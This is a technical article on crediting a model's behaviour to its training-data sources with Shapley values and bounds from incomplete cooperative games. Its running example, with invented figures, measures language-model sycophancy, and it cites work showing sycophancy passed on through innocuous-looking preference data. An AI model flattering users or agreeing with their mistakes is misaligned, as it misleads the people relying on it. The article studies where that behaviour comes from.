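# Crediting data sources for a trained model's behaviour when few retraining runs are affordable: completions and bounds from incomplete cooperative games

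## Credit for data sources as a cooperative game, and what retraining costs

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's training data shaped its behaviour. Researchers often attribute behaviour to single documents or examples, but they can also attribute it to whole sources, such as a web crawl, a licensed archive, or a set of instructions with sample answers. A developer who trains a model on several sources and then finds some behaviour in it, welcome or unwelcome, may want to know how much each source contributed.

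Cooperative game theory studies how to divide the proceeds of joint work. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, credits each participant with the average difference that participant makes on joining a group of the others. Computing it for training data requires training a model on every possible subset of the sources, which few developers can pay for. Often they can afford only one run per source and one run on all the sources together. The theory of incomplete cooperative games covers such cases, where the worth of many groups is unknown. A developer can either fill in the missing values by a rule and report one score per source, or work out how low and how high each score could be and report an interval.

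Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, is a good test case. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed it through the training of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published checkpoints from every stage. They found that most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate curated answers. Many researchers had blamed the next stage, preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. On all three benchmarks, the fine-tuned checkpoints scored at least 92 per cent as high as the preference-trained ones. Yang and colleagues also ranked individual datasets by how strongly their text activated a direction inside the model associated with sycophancy, and the top four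 in each model family were fine-tuning datasets. They acknowledge that this ranking does not establish cause. To find out what a dataset did, somebody has to train with it and without it. Reading the data is not a safe substitute, since *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a seemingly benign preference dataset that passed on a teacher model's sycophancy.

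Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on four sources: role-play dialogues, customer-service transcripts, advice from a web forum, and worked maths problems. The developer tests the model on prompts in which a user states a mistaken opinion, and records how often the model agrees. The rate is 10 per cent before fine-tuning and 70 per cent after fine-tuning on all four sources. The problem is to decide how much of the 60-point rise to credit to each source.

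Several groups now want answers at this level, for different reasons. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) cites the need to reward data providers and protect copyright. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) builds the Shapley value into a pricing scheme for language-model training data. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, want to identify which sources of preference data are responsible for a model's undesirable behaviour. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, connect attribution with governance and accountability. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, would rather use attribution to choose the next round of data. They warn that past credit is a poor guide to that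 choice, because a model may already have learned most of what a once-useful source contains.

### Players, coalitions and values

The *players* are the n data sources. A *coalition* is any subset S of the players, and the *grand coalition* N is all of them. The *value* v(S) is the measured behaviour of a model trained on the sources in S, minus the same measurement on the baseline model from which training starts. Training on the empty coalition leaves the baseline unchanged, so v(∅) = 0. A *solo run* trains on one source, the *full run* on all sources, and a *leave-one-out run* on all but one. The *game* is the list of values v(S) for every coalition.

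The choice of baseline can change the sign of the credit. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. For SmolLM3, Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 65.9 per cent in the pretrained model, 24.5 per cent after mid-training (an extra round on a smaller and cleaner mix) and 53.4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. With the mid-training checkpoint as baseline, the fine-tuning data gets credit for a rise of 28.9 points. If the baseline is instead the pretrained model, and mid-training and fine-tuning are treated as one block, that block gets credit for a fall of 12.5 points.

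The choice of metric matters as much. Fine-tuning on the same data lowered Tülu 3's SycEval score from 59.0 to 50.9 per cent, but raised its score from 72.1 to 84.8 on a benchmark of agreement with users' opinions and from 47.5 to 74.5 on one of flattering personal advice. Tamine and colleagues state that a source's valuation is relative to the chosen measure and is not an intrinsic property of the source. They valued nine sources with three reward models (models that score answers) and found the results broadly consistent, though two sources, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood apart from the other sources on one reward model's scale.

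Even for a single metric, the choice of scale can change whether two sources appear to reinforce each other. Suppose each source alone raises a rate from 1 to 5 per cent, and both together raise it to 15 per cent. In percentage points they reinforce each other, since the joint gain of 14 is more than the sum of the separate gains, 4 + 4. In log-odds, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p, each source alone adds 1.65 and the pair adds 2.86, which is less than the sum of 3.30. A developer should therefore choose the scale before looking at the results.

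The training recipe also has to stay fixed. A run on one small source can match the full run in either passes over the data or training steps, and the two choices may well give different values.

The definition also applies to players other than data sources. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the players found in practice into features, single examples, datasets, and products of data such as trained models. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software package for computing Shapley values, includes games whose players are the individual trees of a random forest. The players can also be parts of one network, with v(S) measured while only the parts in S are active. Measuring v(S) in these network games usually takes much less computation, because the developer can switch off a part without retraining.

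A score from such a game only compares training with a source to training without it. Matlin and colleagues point out that removing data, changing its weight and replacing a mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate for one does not carry over to another. We therefore can't use a high score for the role-play dialogues to predict what doubling them would do. They also note that broad categories can conceal opposing effects. For example, half of a source with a score near zero may raise sycophancy while the other half lowers it.

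### The Shapley value

The *marginal contribution* of source i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value φ_i is a weighted average of these differences over all such coalitions:

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of sources in S. If the sources arrive one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

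Sorting the coalitions by size gives a form that is easier to work with when runs are scarce. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, write it this way:

φ_i = (1/n) × [ m_i(0) + m_i(1) + … + m_i(n − 1) ]

where m_i(k) is the plain average of source i's marginal contributions to all coalitions of k other sources. Every size counts equally, however many coalitions it has. With four sources, the one coalition of size 0 has weight 1/4, the three of size 1 have 1/12 each, the three of size 2 have 1/12 each, and the one of size 3 has 1/4. The first term, m_i(0), is the source's solo value. The last, m_i(n − 1), is the leave-one-out difference v(N) − v(N∖{i}). So a solo run supplies one of the n terms, a leave-one-out run (with the full run) supplies one more, and everything between them needs other coalitions.

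For example, if sources A and B have solo values of 0.40 and 0.20 and a joint value of 0.50, A adds 0.40 when it joins first and 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 when it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. B adds 0.20 when it joins first and 0.10 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The Shapley values sum to the joint value of 0.50, while the solo values sum to 0.60 and the leave-one-out differences sum to 0.40.

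Four conditions, the axioms, single out this rule.

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to v(N), so the whole change from the baseline finds an owner.
- *Symmetry*: two sources that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- *Null player*: a source that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if the metric is a sum of two metrics, each source's score is the sum of its scores on the two. A developer can compute credit for sycophancy on medical and on mathematical questions separately and add them up.

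Without efficiency, the other three conditions do not single out the Shapley value, because the leave-one-out difference also meets them. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, listed only those three and stated that they fix the value up to a constant factor, which is too strong. Muschalik and colleagues describe a whole family of such rules, the semivalues, of which only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency. Leave-one-out credit has a practical problem when two sources are copies of each other. Removing either changes nothing, so both score zero, even if the behaviour came entirely from them. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between them.

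Two papers from 2019 applied the Shapley value to training data. Ghorbani and Zou allowed a source to be a single example or a set. Most of their experiments value single examples, but one treats 22 health centres across the UK as the players. The model, a random forest, predicted later diagnoses of cancer from patient records. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. They suggested this was because age is the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but the diagnosed and healthy patients from Nottingham did not differ significantly in age. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, by Jia, Dao and colleagues, grew out of a planned market in which analysts would pay hospital patients for the use of their records. Jia and colleagues stressed that the calculation is demanding both because the number of coalitions grows exponentially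 and because each coalition requires training a model. Both papers used sampling to estimate the values.

### Counting the runs

Computing exact Shapley values for n data sources takes 2^n − 1 training runs, one for each non-empty coalition. The baseline, which is the empty coalition, has to be measured but requires no training. Training on each source alone and on all the sources together takes n + 1 runs.

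| Sources | Every coalition | Solo and full runs | Solo, leave-one-out and full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| 9 | 511 | 10 | 19 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 11 | 21 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 21 | 41 |

With three sources, the leave-one-out runs are the pairs, so no coalition is missing. From four sources on, some coalitions are missing, and their number grows quickly. The row for nine sources matches the preference data that Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues studied, where the direct method would have taken 511 alignment runs. Muschalik and colleagues evaluated every coalition in benchmark games of up to 16 players, which took at most 65,536 evaluations per game. This isn't feasible when each evaluation is a language-model training run. Lin and colleagues put the time per evaluation at hours to months when models need retraining, compared with milliseconds in traditional game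 theory.

But runs differ in how much compute they need. Suppose that compute is proportional to the amount of data and that the sources are non-overlapping sets of text, and let one unit be the compute for the full run. The n solo runs together train on each source once, so they take one unit in total, however unequal the sources are in size. A leave-one-out run takes one unit minus the missing source's share, so all n of them take n − 1 units. Each source belongs to 2^(n−1) coalitions, so training on every coalition to get the complete game takes 2^(n−1) units.

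For four sources, that makes 8 units: one for the solo runs, three for the six pairs, three for the four leave-one-out runs and one for the full run. For ten sources, it makes 512. A developer who means to release the model needs the full run anyway, and the solo runs together add about one more unit, which is expensive for a large model but conceivable. The nine units of leave-one-out runs for ten sources are harder to justify. Solo runs lose their advantage if the developer gives every run the same number of training steps, because all runs then take the same amount of compute.

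An *incomplete game* is one in which only some coalitions have known values; *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games* (2024) defines it by listing those coalitions. *Minimal information* will mean that the developer has only the solo runs and the full run.

### Sources that overlap and sources that reinforce one another

Knowing five of the fifteen numbers doesn't constrain the other ten unless the developer assumes something about how sources combine. Game theory has names for the usual assumptions.

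| Property | Condition | Example in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Superadditive | v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for S and T with no source in common | Complementary sources: one contains text in a rare language, the other instructions in English, and the model follows instructions in the rare language only after both |
| Subadditive | v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T) for S and T with no source in common | Duplicated sources: two scrapes of the same forum have no more effect together than one alone |
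| Supermodular (convex) | A source's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows | Three sources each cover one step of a procedure, and the model can carry it out only after all three |
| Submodular | A source's marginal contribution never rises as the coalition it joins grows | Web crawls with many pages in common: the more crawls are already in, the fewer new pages the next one adds |
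| Monotone | v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever T contains S | Every source pushes the behaviour up or leaves it alone; dialogues in which an assistant corrects its user would probably break this for sycophancy |

Supermodular games are always superadditive, and submodular games are always subadditive, but the converses are false. Suppose a behaviour has value 0.30 when at least two of three sources are present, and 0 otherwise. This game is superadditive, but it is not supermodular, because a source adds 0 on its own, 0.30 when one other source is present and 0 when both others are. Supermodularity and submodularity are the stronger assumptions, so they restrict the missing values more but are more likely to be false.

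The *dividend* of a coalition is the part of its value that does not come from the smaller coalitions inside it. For a single source it is the solo value. For a pair it is d({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}), and in general it is v(S) minus the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside S. Two copies of a source with value 0.30 have a dividend of 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.30 = −0.30, while complementary sources have a positive one. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its coalition. In the two-source game above, the pair's dividend is 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.20 = −0.10, so each source loses 0.05 from its solo value, which gives 0.35 and 0.15 again. A *positive game* has no negative dividends. Positive games form a subset of the convex ones, as *Positivity and convexity in incomplete cooperative games* (2020) sets out, so positivity is the strongest of the assumptions under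 which sources reinforce each other.

Which assumption suits training data depends on the sources. Tamine, Vono and colleagues describe online retailers who each hold data on part of a customer's browsing and buying. Pooling that data may support much better models than any one retailer's data could, which suggests reinforcement. Ghorbani and Zou, by contrast, cut their computations short because each addition matters less as a training set grows. Such diminishing returns suggest submodular games, at least for similar sources.

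### The running example

In the sycophancy case the developer has trained five models. The figures are invented.

| Run | Agreement with mistaken users | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no fine-tuning | 10% | 0 |
| Source 1 only, role-play dialogues | 40% | 0.30 |
| Source 2 only, customer-service transcripts | 35% | 0.25 |
| Source 3 only, forum advice | 30% | 0.20 |
| Source 4 only, maths problems | 20% | 0.10 |
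| All four sources | 70% | 0.60 |

The solo values sum to 0.85. The *surplus* D is the full-run value minus this sum, here 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25. When the sum is larger than the full-run value, as it is here, it is more convenient to use the *overlap* O = −D, which is 0.25. There is still overlap if we measure gains in log-odds instead of percentages, since the solo gains then sum to 5.53 and the full run gains 3.04.

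Ignoring small variations between runs on the same data, the developer can conclude from the five runs that the game is not superadditive, and therefore not supermodular or positive. It may be subadditive, but the runs do not prove that, because role-play dialogues and customer-service transcripts could reinforce each other while some other combination more than offsets the gain.

The four Shapley values must sum to 0.60, by efficiency, but the solo values sum to 0.85, so they cannot serve as the scores. The developer has only one of the four terms in each source's size-by-size average, which for source 1 is m_1(0) = 0.30. The other three terms depend on six pairs and four triples that nobody has trained. Those ten runs would determine how the total reduction of 0.25 is divided among the sources.

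## From missing runs to an interval: the general method

Each of the ten untrained coalitions in the running example has a value, which the developer could learn by doing the training run. Until then, the developer has to allow for every value it could have. The general method is to consider every complete game that fits the known runs and report the lowest and highest Shapley value that each source gets in any of them.

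### Incomplete games and their extensions

An *extension* of an incomplete game is a complete game that agrees with all the known values and has an assumed property, such as monotonicity. *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games* (Černý, 2022) collects the Shapley values of all the extensions into one set. If the real game has the assumed property, it is one of the extensions, so the set contains its Shapley values.

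*A New Value for Cooperative Games on Intersection-Closed Systems* (Černý, 2025) gives a small example with one missing value. Three sources are worth 1 each on their own. Sources 1 and 3 together are worth 3, as are sources 2 and 3, and all three are worth 7. Sources 1 and 2 together are worth an unknown amount x. The Shapley value of source 3 is then (10 − x)/3. In a monotone game x is between 1 and 7, so source 3 gets between 1 and 3, and the other two share the rest equally.

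The same numbers can describe a situation in which x does not exist. Suppose two hospitals will pool their records only if a third one hosts them. Game theorists call this a restricted game, and one standard treatment sets the dividend of the impossible pair to zero. That amounts to x = 2, which gives 2.67 to source 3 and 2.17 to each of the others. (The paper prints 2.5, 2.5 and 3, which add up to 8 instead of 7.) Černý finds it reasonable to reward source 3 for being the indispensable partner. But if the pair is possible and has not been measured, the zero is a guess. Missing training runs are nearly always like this, since the developer could still train on customer-service transcripts and maths problems. Unmeasured values can be learned, unlike the impossible ones in a restricted game, and *A Partially Defined Game with Costs* (2024) deducts the cost of learning them from the value of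 the grand coalition.

*Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games* (Housman, 2001) credits the idea of partially defined cooperative games to Letscher in 1990, but most accounts start with *A value for partially defined cooperative games* (Willson, 1993), which adapted the Shapley value to games defined only for certain coalitions. According to *Cooperative games with partial information* (Černý, 2021), Masuya and Inuiguchi revived the subject after more than two decades. They first studied it in a conference paper, *Toward the Theory of Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information*, which concentrates on minimal information, and gave a fuller treatment in 2016.

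How many of the missing values the known ones determine depends heavily on the assumption made about the game. Housman, motivated by engineering and accounting studies too expensive to carry out for every coalition, gives a six-player game in which the values of all coalitions of one, two, five and six players are known, 28 values out of 63. The game has no convex extension and exactly one superadditive extension, so assuming superadditivity determines all 35 missing values. Under the weaker assumption that a player who joins a coalition adds at least their solo value, the game has many extensions.

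If no extension exists, the known runs refute the assumption. The five runs in the running example ruled out superadditivity this way.

### The part of the score that is already known

The Shapley value of source i is the average of its n size-by-size terms m_i(0), …, m_i(n − 1). Let A_i(k) be the average value of the coalitions of k sources that include i, and B_i(k) the average value of those that leave it out. When i joins a coalition of k others, the result is a coalition of k + 1 sources that includes i, so m_i(k) = A_i(k + 1) − B_i(k). Adding up the terms and regrouping them by coalition size gives

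φ_i = (1/n) × { [A_i(1) − B_i(1)] + [A_i(2) − B_i(2)] + … + [A_i(n − 1) − B_i(n − 1)] + v(N) }

Under minimal information the developer knows the first bracket, which compares the solo value of i with the mean of the other solo values, and also the final v(N). These make up the known part of the score:

c_i = [ v(i) + v(N) − mean of the other solo values ] / n

For source 1 this is (0.30 + 0.60 − 0.183)/4 = 0.179. Willson's rule gives this number as its single score. The known parts of the four sources add up to 0.60, which is all of v(N), so the missing runs can only move credit between sources.

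The other n − 2 brackets are unknown. Suppose that every missing value lies between L and U, and assume nothing else. Then each bracket lies between −(U − L) and U − L, and the interval is

c_i ± (n − 2)(U − L)/n

Both ends are attainable. The upper end occurs when every missing coalition that includes i has value U and every other missing coalition has value L, and the lower end occurs when these values are swapped.

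With four sources and values between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.5, so source 1's credit could be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.68. The values for an agreement rate that starts at 10 per cent actually lie between −0.10 and 0.90, but the interval is the same because only the width of the range matters. This interval is nearly useless, and adding sources widens it further, with the margin reaching 0.8 for ten sources.

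### Assuming only that no source lowers the behaviour

Monotonicity, one of the mildest assumptions available, implies that every missing coalition's value lies between the highest solo value among its members and the value of the full run.

Source 1's score is largest when every missing coalition that includes it is worth 0.60 and every other missing coalition is worth as much as its best member alone. For example, sources 2 and 3 together are then worth 0.25, and sources 3 and 4 together are worth 0.20. This game is monotone, so it is a valid extension. Source 1 adds 0.30 to the empty coalition, and on average 0.417 to one other source, 0.367 to two and 0.35 to three. Its largest score is the average of these four terms, 0.358.

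The smallest score can be found from source 1's marginal contributions, none of which can be negative in a monotone game. The opposite setting breaks this rule, because sources 2 and 3 would be worth 0.60 together but only 0.30 once source 1 joined them. Source 1 adds 0.30 to the empty coalition. Any pair that includes it is worth at least 0.30, so it adds at least 0.05 to source 2, 0.10 to source 3 and 0.20 to source 4, or 0.117 on average. It may add nothing to larger coalitions. The smallest score is therefore (0.30 + 0.117)/4 = 0.104. A monotone game has this score if all six pairs are worth 0.30, as are the three triples that include source 1, and the remaining triple is worth 0.60.

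| Source | Known part | Values in a range of width 1 | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, role-play dialogues | 0.179 | −0.321 to 0.679 | 0.104 to 0.358 |
| 2, customer-service transcripts | 0.163 | −0.338 to 0.663 | 0.079 to 0.321 |
| 3, forum advice | 0.146 | −0.354 to 0.646 | 0.058 to 0.300 |
| 4, maths problems | 0.113 | −0.388 to 0.613 | 0.025 to 0.267 |

The monotone intervals are about a quarter as wide as the others. All four lie above zero, but this follows from the assumption and is not a finding. The assumption is also open to doubt for source 4. Worked maths problems raised agreement by 10 points on their own, but they might well reduce it in a model that has also seen the role-play dialogues. The five runs cannot rule that out, and if it happens, none of the four monotone intervals is guaranteed to hold.

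### Two linear programs per source

These derivations relied on finding the extreme game by inspection. When the developer has a few extra runs, or wants to combine several assumptions, a computer can search for the extreme game instead.

The method works because the Shapley value is linear in the coalition values. A coalition of s sources has weight 1/[n × C(n − 1, s − 1)] in the score of each of its members and weight −1/[n × C(n − 1, s)] in the score of everybody else, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For source 1 of the running example this comes to

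φ_1 = 0.179 + (1/12) × [v(12) + v(13) + v(14) − v(23) − v(24) − v(34) + v(123) + v(124) + v(134)] − (1/4) × v(234)

where v(12) is short for v({1,2}), and so on. Monotonicity, superadditivity and most of the other usual assumptions are lists of linear inequalities in the same unknowns. Finding the largest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities is a linear program, a standard problem with fast and reliable solvers. Each source needs one program for its largest score and one for its smallest. Every score in between is possible as well, because a weighted average of two extensions is again an extension.

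In *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024) set out this method for economic models whose simulations take a lot of computation. They call the two results the Shapley upper bound and the Shapley lower bound. The user supplies the inequalities, which can express specific beliefs as well as general properties. For instance, a developer who trusts a run's value only to within two points can enter it as a range.

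The drawback is size, since minimal information leaves 2^n − n − 2 unknowns. Monotonicity requires one inequality for each pairing of a coalition with a source that could join it, and superadditivity requires one for each pair of disjoint coalitions.

| Sources | Unknown values | Inequalities, monotone | Inequalities, superadditive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,012 | 5,120 | 28,501 |
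| 15 | 32,751 | 245,760 | 7,141,686 |
| 20 | 1,048,554 | 10,485,760 | 1,742,343,625 |

Programs for ten sources are small for modern solvers, and programs for fifteen should still be manageable under monotonicity. With twenty sources, superadditivity requires 1.7 billion inequalities, too many for an ordinary solver. Kwon and colleagues solved only small problems and left larger ones to future work.

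Some cases need no program, however many sources there are. Extending the argument for source 1 gives the smallest monotone score as [v(i) + the average over the other sources j of max(0, v(i) − v(j))]/n. Closed formulas also exist for several kinds of reinforcing and overlapping sources. Merging sources is another option, since it reduces the number of unknowns. Kwon and colleagues' group Shapley value treats each group as one player, so twenty sources in eight groups leave only 246 unknowns. The developer then needs a solo run for each group, and a group's score will not generally equal the sum of the scores its members would have had.

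### An application with two missing values

Kwon and colleagues tried out their bounds on a 2016 study of Colombia by Coşar, Guner and Tybout. That study used an economic model to simulate three changes: lower costs of firing workers, lower tariffs, and a lower "iceberg" trade cost, which represents the expense of shipping as goods that melt away in transit. It reports results for each change alone, the first two together, and all three together, but not for the two pairs that include the iceberg cost.

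Kwon and colleagues required each missing pair to be worth at least as much as either member alone and at most as much as all three changes together, with an adjustment for changes that lower the outcome. They also capped the missing values at 1.5. The three changes together raise the share of firms' revenue that comes from exports by 1.50, on a scale where the starting level is 1.

| Change | Effect alone | Lower bound | Upper bound | Minimum-norm solution |
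|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing cost | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.257 | 0.175 |
| Tariff | 0.36 | 0.182 | 0.427 | 0.345 |
| Iceberg trade cost | 1.01 | 0.980 | 1.143 | 0.980 |

The iceberg cost ranks first whatever values the missing pairs take. Kwon and colleagues found the other two hard to rank because the intervals for those two overlap.

For other outcomes the bounds were much less informative. The firing cost's share of the change in the rate at which firms close runs from −0.542 to −0.073. The lower end requires the tariff and iceberg changes together to raise the closure rate by 150 per cent, although none of the published simulations moved it by more than 13 per cent. The cap of 1.5, which was chosen in advance, therefore set this end of the interval. For three other outcomes, including job turnover, the constraints contradicted one another, and Kwon and colleagues dropped those outcomes.

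The last column of the table is their proposal for readers who want a single set of scores. The *minimum-norm solution* picks, from all the extensions, the one whose Shapley values are closest to an equal split of v(N). Its scores always add up to v(N), but they are biased towards equality. This bias puts the iceberg cost at the bottom of its interval. For the spread of wages across firms, an equal split was possible, so the solution gave each change 0.06, even though on their own the changes had effects of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.03.

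The running example has the same problem. Monotonicity allows an equal split, for example with all six pairs at 0.35 and the triples that leave out sources 1, 2, 3 and 4 at 0.5875, 0.5375, 0.4875 and 0.3875 respectively. The minimum-norm solution therefore gives 0.15 to every source, so the maths problems get as much blame for the model's sycophancy as the role-play dialogues. A developer could get the same answer by ignoring the solo runs and dividing 0.60 by four. I think the bounds are the more useful half of the proposal.

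### Comparing two sources

The sources' scores cannot all be at the upper ends of their intervals at once, or all at the lower ends. In the running example, the four monotone upper ends add up to 1.246 and the lower ends to 0.267, but the real scores must add up to 0.60. Source 1 reaches its upper end only if sources 2, 3 and 4 are together worth 0.25, while source 2 reaches its upper end only if those three are worth 0.60. *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games* describes how, when people overlook this, each participant claims the score from their own most favourable extension, and the claims add up to more than there is to share. One of its examples is companies that ask exorbitant prices for the data they sell.

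For the same reason, overlapping intervals do not show that two sources are impossible to rank. The developer should put bounds on the difference between the two scores. Jia and colleagues proved a convenient formula for it:

φ_i − φ_j = 1/(n − 1) × Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ] / C(n − 2, |S|)

Each term swaps one source for the other and leaves the rest of the coalition alone. Coalitions that include both sources, or neither, cancel out. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025) uses a version of this formula to compare two data owners without estimating either one's score. For sources 1 and 4 it reads

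φ_1 − φ_4 = (1/3) × { 0.20 + ½ × [v(12) − v(24) + v(13) − v(34)] + v(123) − v(234) }

Only six of the ten unknowns are left. The expression is linear, so two more programs give its largest and smallest values.

If the developer knows only that values lie between L and U, the margin on the difference is (n − 2)(U − L)/(n − 1), or 0.667 here. Subtracting the ends of the two separate intervals would give a margin of 1. Under monotonicity the difference lies between −0.133 and 0.308, which is only slightly narrower than the range of −0.163 to 0.333 from the separate intervals, and either source could still have the higher score. In the Colombian example, the formula gives a range of −0.075 to 0.415 for the tariff's score minus the firing cost's, so the two missing simulations could also reverse that order.

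The direct comparison helps most when the developer knows something about the two sources relative to each other. Suppose the developer can safely assume, in addition to monotonicity, that replacing the maths problems with the role-play dialogues never lowers agreement, whatever else is in the mix. The separate intervals still overlap, at 0.104 to 0.358 for source 1 and 0.025 to 0.192 for source 4. But every bracketed term in the formula is now zero or more, so source 1's score is higher by at least 0.20/3, or 0.067, in every extension.

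## Bounds when sources reinforce one another

Assuming only monotonicity gives wide intervals, because sources may either overlap or reinforce one another. A developer who has reason to expect reinforcement can get narrower intervals from simple formulas that work for any number of sources.

The running example has a surplus of −0.25, so no superadditive game fits it, and this section needs a different example. Suppose a developer wants a model to follow instructions in Faroese, a language with little text online. The value of a run is the share of Faroese test instructions the model follows, minus the baseline's share. The figures in this example are also invented.

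| Run | Value |
|---|---|
| Source 1 only, Faroese instructions with answers | 0.25 |
| Source 2 only, Faroese news | 0.10 |
| Source 3 only, English instructions with answers | 0.05 |
| Source 4 only, programming exercises | 0 |
| All four sources | 0.60 |

The solo values sum to 0.40, so D = 0.20. Superadditivity, supermodularity and positivity all require D to be at least zero, and positivity also requires that no solo value is negative. But a positive D doesn't prove any of them, since strong reinforcement between sources 2 and 3 could outweigh an overlap between sources 1 and 2. *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games* works with superadditive games throughout, but warns that SHAP, a popular method for crediting a model's input features, may not produce a superadditive game.

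Let the surplus D(S) of a coalition S be v(S) minus the solo values of its members, so that a single source has surplus 0 and D(N) = D. Subtracting the solo values shifts both sides of every superadditivity or supermodularity condition by the same amount, so the surpluses form a game of the same kind. The Shapley value of source i is v(i) plus its Shapley value in the game of surpluses. Bounding it therefore requires finding how much of D source i could get.

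### How low and how high each coalition can be

Masuya and Inuiguchi found the smallest and largest value that each coalition can take in any superadditive extension. The *lower game* lists the smallest values and the *upper game* the largest:

lower(S) = the largest total v(S₁) + … + v(S_k) over all ways of dividing S into known coalitions

upper(S) = the smallest v(T) − lower(T∖S) over all known coalitions T that contain S

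The first formula holds because, in a superadditive game, a coalition is worth at least as much as the sum of its parts, so each way of dividing it into measured parts gives a lower bound. The second holds because the separate values of S and the rest of T cannot add up to more than the value of T.

Under minimal information the only known parts are single sources, and the only known coalition that contains a missing one is N. The lower value is then the sum of the members' solo values, and the upper value is that sum plus D. For sources 3 and 4 together the range is 0.05 to 0.25. (*Positivity and convexity in incomplete cooperative games* prints the upper value as v(N). That can't be right in general: if sources 3 and 4 were worth 0.60 together, the full run would have to reach at least 0.95.)

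An extra training run can narrow the bounds on coalitions of sources that no model has been trained on. Suppose the developer trains on sources 1 and 2 together and measures 0.45. The lower bound for sources 1, 2 and 3 rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and the upper bound for sources 3 and 4 falls from 0.25 to 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15.

A superadditive extension can reach any one of these limits, but none reaches them all. Without the extra run, sources 1 and 2 could together be worth 0.55, or sources 3 and 4 could together be worth 0.25, but not both, because the values of the two pairs would then add up to 0.20 more than the value of the full run.

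### The superadditive interval

Source i gets its largest possible score when every missing coalition that includes i takes its upper value and every other missing coalition takes its lower value. *Reducing Optimism Bias* calls the result the player's utopian game. It is superadditive because at most one of two disjoint coalitions includes i, so at most one has surplus D, and if one does, their union does too.

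In this game source i adds v(i) to the empty coalition and v(i) + D to every other one. The empty coalition accounts for one of the n equally weighted sizes, so

largest φ_i = v(i) + (1 − 1/n) D

The smallest score a source can get is v(i), because superadditivity means that it adds at least its solo value to any coalition it joins. It may add no more than that, for example if two of the other sources produce the whole surplus between them. This example requires at least three sources. With only two, no coalition values are missing, and each source gets v(i) + D/2.

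The interval for n ≥ 3 is therefore v(i) to v(i) + (1 − 1/n)D. At the upper end, source i receives three quarters of the surplus when there are four sources and nine tenths when there are ten. It scores this high only when there is no surplus without it, adding any one other source to it produces the full surplus, and further sources add only their solo values.

When the surplus D is zero, the interval shrinks to a point. A developer who is sure the game is superadditive then knows the whole game after n + 1 runs, and each source's Shapley value equals its solo value.

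### No more than half of the surplus

Positive games have a narrower interval, which is quickest to derive from dividends. *Positivity of Incomplete Cooperative Games Revisited* (Černý, 2025) gives a two-stage procedure for constructing positive extensions, which first sorts the coalitions into groups and then divides a fixed total within each group. Under minimal information, each single source forms its own group, and its dividend is its solo value. All larger coalitions form one group, whose dividends must add up to D. With four sources there are eleven such coalitions, and any division of D among them into non-negative parts gives a positive extension.

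The Shapley value splits each of these dividends equally among at least two sources, so source i gets at most half of D. It gets exactly half if all of D belongs to a pair that includes i, and nothing beyond its solo value if all of D belongs to a coalition without i. For three or more sources the interval is

v(i) to v(i) + D/2

Supermodular games need a longer argument, because some of their dividends may be negative. Let a(k) be the average surplus of the coalitions made up of source i and k others, and b(k) the average surplus of the coalitions of k others without i. Then

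φ_i = v(i) + (1/n) × { [a(0) − b(0)] + [a(1) − b(1)] + … + [a(n − 1) − b(n − 1)] }

The first average, a(0), is 0, and the last, a(n − 1), is D. Suppose the other sources join source i one at a time, in random order. In a supermodular game a source adds at least as much when it joins later, so on average each step from a(k) to a(k + 1) is at least as large as the one before. A sequence whose steps never shrink cannot rise above the straight line between its ends, so a(k) ≤ kD/(n − 1). Since no b(k) is negative and the average of 0, 1/(n − 1), 2/(n − 1), …, 1 is one half, φ_i is at most v(i) + D/2.

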